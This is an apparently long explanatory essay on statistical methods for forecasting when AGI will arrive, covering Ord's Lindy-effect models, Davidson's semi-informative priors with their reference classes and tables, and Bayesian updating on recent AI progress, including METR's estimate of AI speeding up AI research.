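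With only two possible rates, his estimate cannot fall below 1 per cent. For the age rule, he has to consider a continuous range of rates down to zero. Ord takes every rate between zero and some maximum K to be equally likely. Averaging the chance of survival over all these rates gives:

chance of lasting beyond t years = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible, and the chance is close to 1/(Kt). Doubling t then halves the chance, which is the age rule. The exponent of 1 comes from treating low and high values of an unknown constant rate as equally likely.

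For AI research, the result depends on the maximum rate assumed. If a forecaster in 1956 should have considered rates of up to 10 per cent a year, today's median date is 2096, as before. If nothing above 2 per cent was plausible, 70 years of failure are much less surprising and so are weaker evidence about the rate. The estimated chance of AGI is then about 0.8 per cent a year, and the median date is about 2137.

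A smoother prior has a similar effect. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, a paper that uses the length of strikes as its example, studies mixtures of constant rates drawn from a gamma distribution. For these mixtures, the median remaining time rises linearly with age but doesn't have to start at zero. In the simplest case, it equals the original median plus the age. Someone who gave AGI a median wait of 30 years in 1956 would now, 70 years later, give it 100 more years, for a median date of 2126. This avoids the absurd forecast of AGI within months of the Dartmouth workshop, but it makes today's forecast later.

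### Rates that rise

If partial results accumulate, the chance of AGI rises from year to year instead of staying constant. Ord finds that the Lindy effect often holds even when the hazard rate rises.

He lets the hazard rate grow as a power of time, k × t^β, where β is known and k is not. Every value of k up to some maximum is again equally likely. For large t, the chance of lasting beyond t falls in proportion to 1/t^(β + 1), so durations have a Pareto tail with an exponent of β + 1. The true hazard rate rises, but each further year without success is also evidence that k is small, and this evidence lowers the estimated rate by more than the passage of time raises it.

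The Lindy effect still holds, but the dates change a lot. If the chance of AGI grows in proportion to the field's age, β is 1 and the exponent is 2, so the median date is 2055 instead of 2096. If it grows with the square of the age, the exponent is 3 and the median date is 2044. Someone who believes that research accumulates can therefore accept the Lindy effect but not the age rule. If the chance falls because researchers have already tried the easy ideas, β is negative and the median date is later than 2096. A hazard rate that falls faster than 1/t would leave some chance that AGI never arrives.

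If the hazard rate grows exponentially, its growth outweighs the evidence from survival, and the expected remaining time stops increasing with age. Ord suggests that this is why people don't show the Lindy effect, since their risk of death rises exponentially in later life. This matters for AI because the effort going into the field has sometimes grown exponentially.

The effect also fades if the hazard rate has a positive minimum. Once nearly all the badly run restaurants have closed, the closure rate settles at 5 per cent, and a restaurant that has survived for 50 years has no better prospects than one that has survived for 20. Similarly, a forecaster who is sure that AGI has at least a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year will never have a median wait of more than 69 years, however long the field has gone without success. If he thinks all higher rates equally likely, his median today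 is about 32 more years, or 2058. The age rule holds only if rates arbitrarily close to zero remain possible, so it is a poor fit for anyone who is confident that AGI is within reach.

### Effects in the world and effects in our beliefs

Ord distinguishes the empirical Lindy effect, which is a fact about how long things last, from the epistemic Lindy effect, which is a fact about what we should expect. Researchers can test for the empirical effect by collecting lifespans and checking whether the hazard rate falls with age. They have found it in some cases but not in others.

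Many insects, frogs and grasses show the Lindy effect for much of their lives, because most of their offspring die young. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) plotted how many species of even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer, pigs and cattle, survived to each age. It found no Lindy effect among them, because old and young species had the same risk of extinction.

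*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found the Lindy effect in knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between people, places and other things. Over most of the range of ages in the data, the longer a fact had stood, the less likely a newer one was to replace it. The curve that fitted best had a hazard rate that rises briefly and then falls. The paper attributes the good fit to the mixture of facts in the data, since facts about different things go out of date at different speeds.

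Nobody can run such a test for AGI, because there is only one wait for AGI and it isn't over. The age rule is therefore a claim about what we should believe, and experiments cannot refute it directly. Ord thinks the useful question about an epistemic effect is which priors, models and evidence produce it. Someone who has seen a table of human death rates knows so much about lifespans that learning of one person's survival to 60 hardly changes their view of them. We have no such table for AGI, so the length of the wait has more influence on a reasonable forecast. It would have less influence if we had other evidence of roughly how fast the chance of success is changing.

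### Waiting for a clear view of AGI

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used a Pareto distribution to forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI requires, rather than when AGI itself will arrive. They compared the arrival of AGI to an aircraft taking off, and wanted to predict "when it will start taxiing to the runway". Benja Fallenstein was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and Alex Mennen was a student at Berkeley.

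Their choice avoids a problem with the age rule, which is that a Pareto distribution always gives some chance of success in the next few minutes. In 2013 nobody had to take seriously the idea that AGI would arrive the same day. A discovery that makes the rest of the path clear could come with much less warning than AGI itself.

They gave three justifications for the Pareto distribution:

- **Dimensional analysis.** A forecast in years has to be based on some other quantity in years. If the only one available is the time so far, the chance that the total duration doubles must be the same at every age, and this implies a Pareto distribution. It doesn't fix the exponent, which the Global Priorities Project suggests estimating from a broad class of problems that people have already solved.
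- **Stable distributions.** These are distributions that keep their shape when one adds up independent quantities that follow them. Apart from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, they all have Pareto tails. The argument would suit a project made up of many steps whose lengths vary enormously. If the lengths vary only moderately, their sum approaches a normal distribution, which has no Lindy effect.
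- **Laplace's rule.** An unknown constant hazard rate leads to a Pareto distribution, as shown above.

An AI-generated abstract of the paper puts the chance that taxiing begins within 30 years at 13 per cent and the chance that it begins between 40 and 90 years from now at 20 per cent. These figures cannot both be right. A constant hazard rate that gives 13 per cent for the first 30 years gives only 17 per cent for the later period, and a Pareto distribution gives even less because its hazard rate falls over time. For a field 60 years old, the age rule gives exactly 20 per cent for the later period but 33 per cent for the first 30 years, so "13" is probably a mistake for "33".

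Fallenstein and Mennen's forecast is difficult to check because people can disagree about whether taxiing has begun. Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years think it has. If they are right, the wait that the model describes is over, and the model can no longer help predict when AGI will arrive.

Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced the work, quotes their recommendation of "a much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a less skewed distribution with the same median would justify. For example, the age rule gives a 12.5 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, whereas a normal distribution with the same median of 2096 and a standard deviation of 20 years gives about 0.1 per cent.

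A 2015 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gives another reason to emphasise early dates. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe. The first contributions to a problem usually achieve more than later ones, so an extra year of work is worth more if AGI arrives in 2036 than if it arrives in 2096. Safety researchers should therefore give early dates more attention than their probability alone would justify.

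## The view that the starting odds must come from comparable technologies

The age rule and Laplace's rule use only the date AI research started and the fact that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson argued in 2021 that forecasters also know roughly how long other difficult technologies took, and that they should use that record to set the odds AI research had at the outset, before counting any years of failure. His report is the fullest statement of this view.

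### What Laplace's rule implied in 1956

After N years without AGI, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI arriving in the next year at 1/(N + 2). When AI research began, N was zero, so the rule gave AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year and a 10/11 chance, or 91 per cent, of arriving within ten years. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 per cent. Davidson rejects these odds because highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The rule would also give the same forecast for any new project, whether its goal was trivial or practically impossible.

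The Dartmouth organisers might have found such odds less strange. In a discussion of the point on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, Nuño Sempere told Davidson that the participants at Dartmouth had been "gloriously optimistic" (Davidson 2021, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*). Davidson wasn't sure that even they would have given AGI a 90 per cent chance within a decade, and thought they would have been wrong to. Some of the best examples he listed of quick and dramatic technological progress took more than 50 years on average to reach the milestone, and his list left out all the projects that failed. He accepts the organisers' optimism as some reason for higher starting odds, but not for odds as high as 50 per cent.

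The same problem arises with the month-old building, which by the rule should stand for only about another month. If we know that half of all buildings stand for at least 60 years, a sensible forecast for this one is about 60 more years, and the month it has already stood makes almost no difference. For a building that has stood for 600 years, age is a much better guide than the typical lifespan. Davidson accepts that the rule is roughly right for something that has already lasted much longer than we expected.

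*Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a page on a personal wiki, disputes what the example proves. It agrees that we should use the evidence from all the other buildings we know about, but says that someone who had never seen a building would be reasonable to guess another month. That guess would be wrong, but with so little data every other method would go wrong too. So the example counts against the age rule for AGI only if other technologies resemble AGI closely enough for us to learn something about AGI from them.

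### The first-trial probability

Davidson's replacement for Laplace's rule changes one number:

chance that the next trial succeeds after N failures = 1/(N + m)

Before the first trial, N is zero and the chance is 1/m. This is the first-trial probability, and the forecaster chooses it from the record of comparable projects. Laplace's rule is the special case in which m is 2. Davidson keeps Laplace's one imaginary success but adds m − 1 imaginary failures instead of one. (In mathematical terms, he replaces the uniform prior on the yearly chance of success with a beta distribution, which can make small chances more likely than large ones.)

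To get the chance that the next t trials all fail, we multiply the chances of failure for each trial. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves:

chance that the next t trials all fail = (N + m − 1)/(N + m − 1 + t)

In Davidson's worked example, m is 100. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/164. The chance of 16 more years without AGI, up to the end of 2036, was 163/179, or 91 per cent. That left a 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule gave 20 per cent for the same period.

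The median further wait is N + m − 1 trials, which is m − 1 at the outset. Someone who gives AGI a first-trial probability of 1/300 is therefore saying that, in 1956, they would have given it an even chance of taking more than 299 years. It is hard to say what chance AGI had in 1957, but a forecaster can instead estimate how long they would have expected the work to take and calculate m from that. This helps with a complaint from a commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, who called the approach "useless" and thought it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability.

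Forecasters can also calculate the first-trial probability, 1/m, from the track record of comparable efforts. If a fraction P of those efforts succeed within t years, then m − 1 equals t(1 − P)/P. In Davidson's invented example, a quarter of hard problems in computer science are solved within 20 years, so m − 1 is 60 and the first-trial probability is 1/61.

Choosing m this way also removes the problem with units that Ada and Byron had with their earthquakes. A median of 299 years is a median of 3,588 months, so a forecaster who switches from years to months also changes the first-trial probability from 1/300 to about 1/3,600, and the forecast stays almost exactly the same.

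A second setting, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, v, controls how much each failure counts. The probability of success on the next trial is then 1/(m + N/v). He mostly sets v to 1, which gives the formula above. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With v at 1, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. With v at 0.1, it falls to 1/600. Davidson finds this change far too large, since 50 failures would not greatly surprise someone who expected a 1 in 100 chance each year. With v at 10, the chance falls only to 1/105, and only to 1/110 after 100 failures, which he finds too small a change.

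He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. The choice matters little for the next few decades if m is large. With m at 300, lowering the value from 1 to 0.5 reduced his 2021 estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, suggested using a higher value if AGI clearly belonged to one class of projects that were all about equally hard, since we could then be confident of its difficulty. On their reasoning, a low value makes more sense because AGI resembles several classes, each containing both easy and hard projects.

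### Four reference classes

Davidson gives most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. Fields of this kind have often succeeded within a few decades:

- In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force. By 1945 they had built an atom bomb, and by 1951 a nuclear power plant.
- In 1927 biologists did not know that DNA carries genetic information. By 1957 they understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related.
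- Before 1900 nobody had achieved sustained and controlled flight in a machine heavier than air. By 1969 people had landed on the moon and flown a jumbo jet.

The full report lists 11 such cases, with a median completion time of 75 years. If AGI were typical of the list, m would be 76. But the list contains only successes, so Davidson lowers the odds. His conservative estimate for this class is 1/300, which gives a 25 per cent chance of success within 100 years. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, which gives an even chance within 50 years. His lower bound is 1/3,000 in the full report and 1/1,000 in the shorter version, where he wants at least a 5 per cent chance in the first 50 years.

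The size of this discount matters more than anything else in the calculation, but it is based on little data. If two in five comparable efforts eventually succeed, and half of those successes come within 75 years, then one in five efforts succeeds within 75 years, which supports an estimate of about 1/300. If four in five eventually succeed, with the same timing, the estimate rises to about 1/114. Nobody has a complete list of the ambitious goals researchers have set for their fields, and Davidson recommends compiling one.

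Another class, the other remarkable technologies that researchers are trying to build, puts an upper limit on the odds, because the same method should apply to them. One EA Forum reader mentioned mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, reliable forecasts more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If every such project had high odds, we should have seen many world-changing inventions in recent decades, and we have not. Davidson supposes that fields were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that, on average, fewer than half a technology should arrive in ten years. Ten technologies over ten years make 100 yearly trials, so each technology has a chance below 1/200 a year. Starting odds of 1/100 fall to 1/200 after a century of failure, so his upper bound for this class is 1/100. If he expects only a quarter of a technology per decade,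 the bound is 1/300. He puts little weight on these numbers because they rest on several assumptions he considers problematic.

AGI would also belong among the technologies that transform work and society. Davidson counts two such transformations in the past 10,000 years, the Neolithic Revolution, when people began farming, and the Industrial Revolution. That averages one per 5,000 years, but technology now improves much faster than it did in ancient times, so he assumes that a year with twice as much technological progress has twice the chance of producing a transformation. On that assumption, the chance for a year such as 1957 was between 1/130 and 1/40, depending on how one measures progress. AGI cannot be more likely than transformative technology in general, so he takes 1/130 as an upper bound in the full report and 1/100 in the shorter one.

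This is a useful way to treat the common objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic, because it converts the objection into a number. That number is compatible with AGI this century, but it depends on what counts as a transformation. Someone who counted four would get a chance of between 1/65 and 1/20.

The last class is mathematical conjectures, included in case AGI depends on a single deep insight. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long notable conjectures stayed open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least relevant. Proving a theorem doesn't seem much like building a machine that can do every kind of office work.

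Davidson combined the classes by judgment, without a formula. The transformative technologies and the other current projects suggest a first-trial probability of no more than about 1/100, and the record of ambitious fields suggests at least 1/1,000. He settled on that range, and his best single estimate is 1/300, "perhaps higher". He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

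### The forecast of 2021

Davidson put the chance of AGI at 4 per cent by 2036 and 18 per cent by 2100, assuming a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one trial per calendar year. His range for the first-trial probability gave 1 to 9 per cent by 2036 and 7 to 33 per cent by 2100. The figures for 2036 rose when he defined trials by growth in researchers or computation instead of by calendar years.

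His final estimate averages over these versions. He gave weights of 30 per cent each to calendar years, researchers and computation, and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then adjusted the weights to reflect that AGI had not arrived by 2020. He illustrates this with a red button. A coin toss has set the chance that each press makes a popping sound at either 80 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5 per cent. If that press is silent, the 1 per cent setting becomes much more likely, and the chance of a pop on the second press drops to about 14 per cent. In the same way, versions of the forecast that gave AGI a high probability of arriving by 2020 lose weight to those that gave it a low one.

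The result was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100, with a range from 5 to 35 per cent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a group that studies trends in AI, derives further dates from this distribution. AGI reaches a 10 per cent chance in about 2044, and the median date is some time after 2100. (The explainer gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 per cent, which seems to be a slip. His figure is 1/300, and 4 per cent is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it.)

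These figures are a forecast from 2021, based on the absence of AGI up to the end of 2020. Davidson calculated that the 8 per cent would fall to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and to about 4 per cent if it had not by the end of 2028. The figure for today is therefore a little over 4 per cent if all his other assumptions are kept, but these include his 2021 expectations of how fast the number of researchers and the amount of computation would grow. He also left out the capabilities of AI systems. At the time he thought including them would lower the near-term odds, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI.

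### The calendar formula at the end of 2026

The simplest version of the formula counts one trial per calendar year since 1956, so updating it requires only a new count of failures. With N = 70, it gives the following figures.

| First-trial probability | Chance, seen from 1956, of no AGI by the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 | Median date now |
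|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 91% | 12.3% | 2097 |
| 1/50 | 41% | 17% | 7.8% | 2145 |
| 1/100 | 59% | 9.2% | 5.6% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 81% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2395 |
| 1/1,000 | 93% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 3095 |

With Davidson's preferred starting odds of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.6 per cent, about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives. The median date moves from 2097 to 2395, although Davidson's framework is a poor guide to dates so far away. We will have much better evidence from the technology long before then.

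Seventy years without AGI greatly lower the forecast in the first row and barely change the one in the last. A forecaster who used Laplace's rule in 1956 gave AGI a 91 per cent chance of arriving in the first decade and now gives it a 12.3 per cent chance of arriving in the next one. A forecaster who began with 1/300 has gone only from 3.2 to 2.6 per cent. He had expected that AGI would probably not arrive by 2026, so he has learned little from its absence.

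Davidson explains this with the weather. Someone arrives in an unfamiliar country, and it does not rain for ten days. If he started out thinking the chance of rain each day was 1/2, his estimate falls to 1/12. If he thought he was in a desert, where the chance was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because he already expected ten dry days.

The long failure to build AGI is therefore a weak argument for thinking it very unlikely soon. In the calendar version, which counts one trial per year since 1956, anyone who gives AGI by 2036 a chance of 1 per cent or less must have started with a first-trial probability of about 1/900 or lower. They already believed AGI would take many centuries, and 70 years of failure have added very little to that belief. But the failure does limit high forecasts, because even the most optimistic starting odds in this version now give at most a 12.5 per cent chance of AGI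 by 2036.

### Whether Laplace's rule is still too high

Sempere argued in the EA Forum discussion that the absurd forecasts Laplace's rule gives for the 1950s don't show that it is a bad guide today. If AGI does not arrive before 2028, the rule gives it about a 10 per cent chance by 2036, which is well within Davidson's range of 1 to 18 per cent and close to his central 8 per cent. The choice of time unit also makes little difference after so many years, as Sempere got 10.2 per cent instead of 10.4 when he repeated the calculation in days.

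Davidson replied that the comparison used two different starting points. His 8 per cent assumed only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. If he assumed that it had not arrived by the end of 2028 either, his figure was about 4 per cent, less than half of Laplace's. He agreed about the unit, but pointed out that it stops mattering only once so much time has passed that, under Laplace's rule, AGI would very likely have arrived already.

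His argument from the early years is weaker than it first appears. In the full report he reasons that Laplace's rule was too optimistic in 1956 and must therefore still be too optimistic, because lowering the first-trial probability also lowers every later forecast. That is true within his formula, where one number determines both the early and the late forecasts, but a forecaster could correct the early years alone. For example, the forecaster could have given AGI no chance before 2000 and divided the remaining probability among later years in the proportions that Laplace's rule gives them. The forecasts for the 1950s would have been sensible, and the forecast today would be exactly the same as Laplace's, a 12.3 per cent chance by 2036.

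The main disagreement is over how likely AI research is to produce AGI between its 71st and 140th years, given that it has not done so in the first 70. Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 50 per cent, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 16 per cent. Choosing between these estimates requires evidence about how long comparable projects take, and there is little of it. The Davidson list of successful projects has a median duration of 75 years, so about half of them took longer than AI research has lasted so far, but the list does not show how many other projects were never finished.

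Davidson has another argument that does not depend on the shape of his formula. A forecaster should not be certain that Laplace's rule was the right starting point, and any doubt grows quickly with each failure. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave a 20 per cent chance to AGI being impossible and 80 per cent to Laplace's rule. Under that rule, 70 years of failure was very unlikely, so by the end of 2026 the forecaster should be about 95 per cent sure that AGI is impossible and give it only a 0.7 per cent chance by 2036. If the forecaster had paired the same doubt with a first-trial probability of 1/100, they would now be about 30 per cent sure that AGI is impossible and would give it a 3.9 per cent chance by 2036, a higher forecast despite the more pessimistic starting odds.

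This is a good reason for anyone with a serious alternative in mind not to have used Laplace's rule in 1956. It doesn't apply to a forecaster who ruled out AGI in the early years, because its absence then didn't surprise them.

Sempere also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. Davidson lowers the starting odds because AGI is "highly ambitious", and then lowers them again for the years of failure, but perhaps we know that AGI is highly ambitious only because researchers have failed for so long. Davidson answered that AGI would also have counted as highly ambitious in 1956, since it would have automated nearly all labour. He added that he had found it hard to justify a first-trial probability above 1/50 from any class of projects. He conceded that knowing about the failure might have influenced his range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, in which case the range is too pessimistic. The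 Dartmouth proposal supports Sempere, because the experts who wrote it had no hindsight and hoped for a significant advance in one summer.

### How much depends on judgement

The academic reviewers proposed other reference classes, including hard business problems, the time a technology takes to go from first idea to realisation, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead cheaply into gold and flying to the moon. Of these ambitions, only flying to the moon has been achieved, and it took thousands of years, so a forecaster who put AGI in this class would start with far lower odds than Davidson's. Davidson grants that other authors would have reached different probabilities, but he thinks imperfect classes are better than none.

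His judgements are also too coarse to reflect small changes in the goal. If the definition of AGI became slightly easier to meet, words such as "ambitious" and "serious" would still fit, and the first-trial probability would probably stay at 1/300. The forecast would change if the goal were instead a program that plays chess like a grandmaster, because the class of transformative technologies would no longer apply.

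The economist Robin Hanson, another reviewer, opens *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) with a complaint about presentation. He says a reader who trusts the author of an ideal mathematical paper can learn its assumptions and conclusions from the opening pages, while in other papers the reader has to search the whole text for important assumptions. The complaint matters because the report's mathematics is simple and its conclusions depend almost entirely on its assumptions. For example, Davidson set the weights in his final average by intuition. Readers who disagree with his inputs can enter their own in an online tool that Tom Adamczewski built for the report.

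Judgement helps in one clear way, by letting Davidson's formula give AGI and the first radio signal from another civilisation different starting odds, so they no longer get almost the same date. He gives a similar answer to the objection that his method would make the philosopher's stone too likely. The stone's forecast is lower because no serious field is trying to make one, people searched for it for centuries, and it is much more likely than AGI to be impossible. Human brains already show that general intelligence can exist.

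### Trials that build on one another

Davidson's formula assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, but researchers build on the work of earlier years. There was practically no chance of developing AGI in 1957, when nobody had the necessary tools, and the chance presumably rose as researchers acquired them. Davidson discusses this objection at length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser.

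One answer is to start the count later, so someone who thinks AGI had no chance in the first ten years can start in 1966. Davidson admits that this only partly solves the problem, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping in a single year.

A better answer is to model the tasks separately. He supposes that AGI requires several independent tasks, each of unknown difficulty, and that it arrives when researchers finish the last one. He sets the odds so that the chance of AGI within the first 100 years stays the same. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, his 2021 figure for AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent with one task to 5.4 per cent with two and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. The forecast rises because AGI becomes less likely in the early decades, so more of the same total probability falls in the later ones. The shift is larger if researchers have to complete the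 tasks in order. After about 50 years, though, the yearly chances in the simple and sequential models differ by less than a factor of two.

Ord's rising hazard rates have an effect of similar size, nearly doubling the age rule's ten-year figure if the chance of AGI grows in proportion to the age of the field. Davidson considers a factor of two small compared with the uncertainty about the first-trial probability, which changes the forecast by a factor of six across his preferred range. The adjustment usually raises the forecast, so a forecaster who believes that research accumulates should probably treat the 2.6 per cent for 2036 as somewhat too low. It can lower the forecast if the forecaster fixes the chance of AGI within 500 years, instead of 100, at a low enough value, because the yearly chance then stays small for longer.

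These models agree only because they assume that nobody knows how many tasks remain, so there could be just one. Suppose instead that a forecaster knew in 2020 that three independent tasks were unfinished after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous odds, each task would have only a 20 per cent chance of completion by 2036. The chance of completing all three would be 0.8 per cent by then and 22 per cent by 2120. Davidson warns that independence is a very strong assumption. If researchers had already solved 997 tasks out of 1,000, the model would still treat the last three as hard, whereas most people would expect them to be solved soon.

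He also argues that his formula need not describe how research works, because a forecaster can directly judge the spread of probability it gives over the total time that AGI will take. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives a one in three chance that AGI takes more than 600 years of effort and a one in five chance that it takes more than 1,200. Davidson thinks that other reasonable spreads, chosen to fit the same reference classes, would give similar forecasts for 2036, but he calls this argument inconclusive. His formula cannot represent every reasonable belief, such as the view that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not in the decades on either side.

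### A single probability for a very uncertain question

One academic reviewer objected to expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but we are much more confident of that figure for the fair coin. The reviewer also doubted that Davidson had thought of everything that might matter. A government could turn against AI research, or a country could attack a rival that seemed close to AGI, and either event would change the odds in later years.

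The difference can affect what people should do. Suppose that one of five equally credible forecasts implies that AGI is near and the other four imply that it is far away. Investing in safety research is worth 3 units if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 unit either way. Averaged over the five forecasts, investing is worth 0.6 units and not investing is worth 1, so someone who acts on the average would not invest. But investing yields 1 unit less than the better choice if AGI is far away, while not investing yields 2 units less if AGI is near. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible shortfall, or regret, would therefore invest.

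## The view that the state of the technology should decide

Davidson left the capabilities of AI systems out of his forecast, and the age rule uses almost nothing except a date. Many forecasters object that this ignores the best evidence available. The age rule would give a median date of 2096 even if AI research had stalled in 1960 and a few dozen people had kept at it ever since without getting a computer to play a decent game of draughts. It would give the same date if, last week, an AI system had passed every test anyone could think of and fallen short of AGI only because it cost slightly more than the people it would replace.

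Someone who has waited half an hour for a train at an unfamiliar station might reasonably expect to wait another half hour, but they should drop that estimate if they see headlights down the line. Gott would agree, since he accepts that better information should replace his figures. The dispute is therefore about whether our knowledge of today's AI is strong evidence, like the headlights, or weaker evidence, like a rumour on the platform that the train is close.

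### What the age rule leaves out

The most obvious thing this method leaves out is what AI systems can already do. For instance, AI's score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

The rule also takes no account of how fast AI is improving. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability, and checked how well each curve predicted results that they had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering it. (Alexander uses the age rule itself to guess how long trends like these will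 last.)

The rule doesn't account for money either. By July 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of $100 billion a year, which helps pay for chips and researchers. The rule gives a year of work on that scale the same weight as a year in the 1970s.

Known obstacles would also affect the chance of AGI. If everyone agreed that AGI needed a component that would take 30 years to develop, the chance of AGI before 2056 would be close to zero, but the rule would still put it at 30 per cent.

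Finally, AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. If better AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI, the hazard rate could climb steeply, whereas it falls every year under the age rule. This may be the age rule's most serious omission, because Ord found that the Lindy effect disappears when the hazard rate grows exponentially.

### Adding the evidence to the rule

A forecaster can use Bayes's theorem to combine the age rule with this evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds. Under the rule, the odds that AGI arrives within y years are y to A, where A is the age of the field. The odds that it arrives by the end of 2030 are therefore 4 to 70, or a 5.4 per cent chance.

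The forecaster then estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely today's evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2030 than if it won't, and multiplies the odds by it. If the ratio is ten, the odds become 40 to 70, and the chance rises to about 36 per cent.

To see why, imagine 740 possible worlds in which AI research has reached the age of 70. By the rule, AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 40 of them and later, or never, in the other 700. Suppose AI in 2026 looks as impressive as it does now in 20 of the 40 worlds (half) and 35 of the 700 (one in twenty). We must be in one of these 55 worlds, and AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 20 of them, or 36 per cent.

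The same method lowers the forecast if the evidence is discouraging. In the world where AI stalled in 1960, the evidence might be a tenth as likely if AGI were near as if it were not. The odds would then be 4 to 700, or a chance of 0.6 per cent.

The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 for several ratios. It also shows how the estimate changes if a forecaster starts from Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 instead of the age rule.

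| How many times likelier the evidence is if AGI is near | Starting from the age rule | Starting from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 15% | 3% |
| 10 | 36% | 10% |
| 30 | 63% | 25% |
| 100 | 85% | 52% |

The forecast passes 50 per cent at a ratio of about 18 for someone who starts from the age rule, and at about 92 for someone who starts from 1/300. So a person who starts from the age rule and thinks AGI will probably come by 2030 must believe that today's evidence is at least about 18 times as likely if AGI is that close than if it is not.

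### Why the ratio is hard to fix

The ratio of ten is only an example, and nobody has a reliable way of working out the real one. One difficulty is that "AGI will not arrive by 2030" covers both AGI in 2031 and AGI in 2500. Suppose that AI as good as today's is equally likely whether AGI arrives by 2030 or between 2031 and 2036, but only a twentieth as likely if AGI arrives after 2036. If we average over all dates after 2030, using the age rule's probabilities, the ratio for 2030 is about 8 rather than 20, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 rises to 32 per cent rather than 53. The chance by the end of 2036 rises from 12.5 to 74 per cent, so evidence can strongly suggest that AGI is close without telling us much about the year.

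We also have only one history of AI, so we can't count how often AI looks this good when AGI is still decades away. Early researchers often thought that a machine able to beat the best human chess players would have to be broadly intelligent, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it could do almost nothing else. A forecaster who had treated chess as strong evidence that AGI was near would have raised his estimate far too much.

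Another difficulty is that the pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose that the test scores, company revenue and speed of research we see are each three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get 27, and the chance of AGI by 2030 would be 61 per cent. But companies earn more because their models are better, and better models also get higher test scores. If all three measured the same thing, the ratio would still be 3 and the chance only 15 per cent. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between, so estimates can differ widely.

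### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. In the autumn of 2026, it studied Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data about models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

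METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

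If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it would have to be speeding up researchers' work by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) Models improve because companies train them with more computation and because researchers find better methods. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods depend on both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal importance, the work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's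 staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

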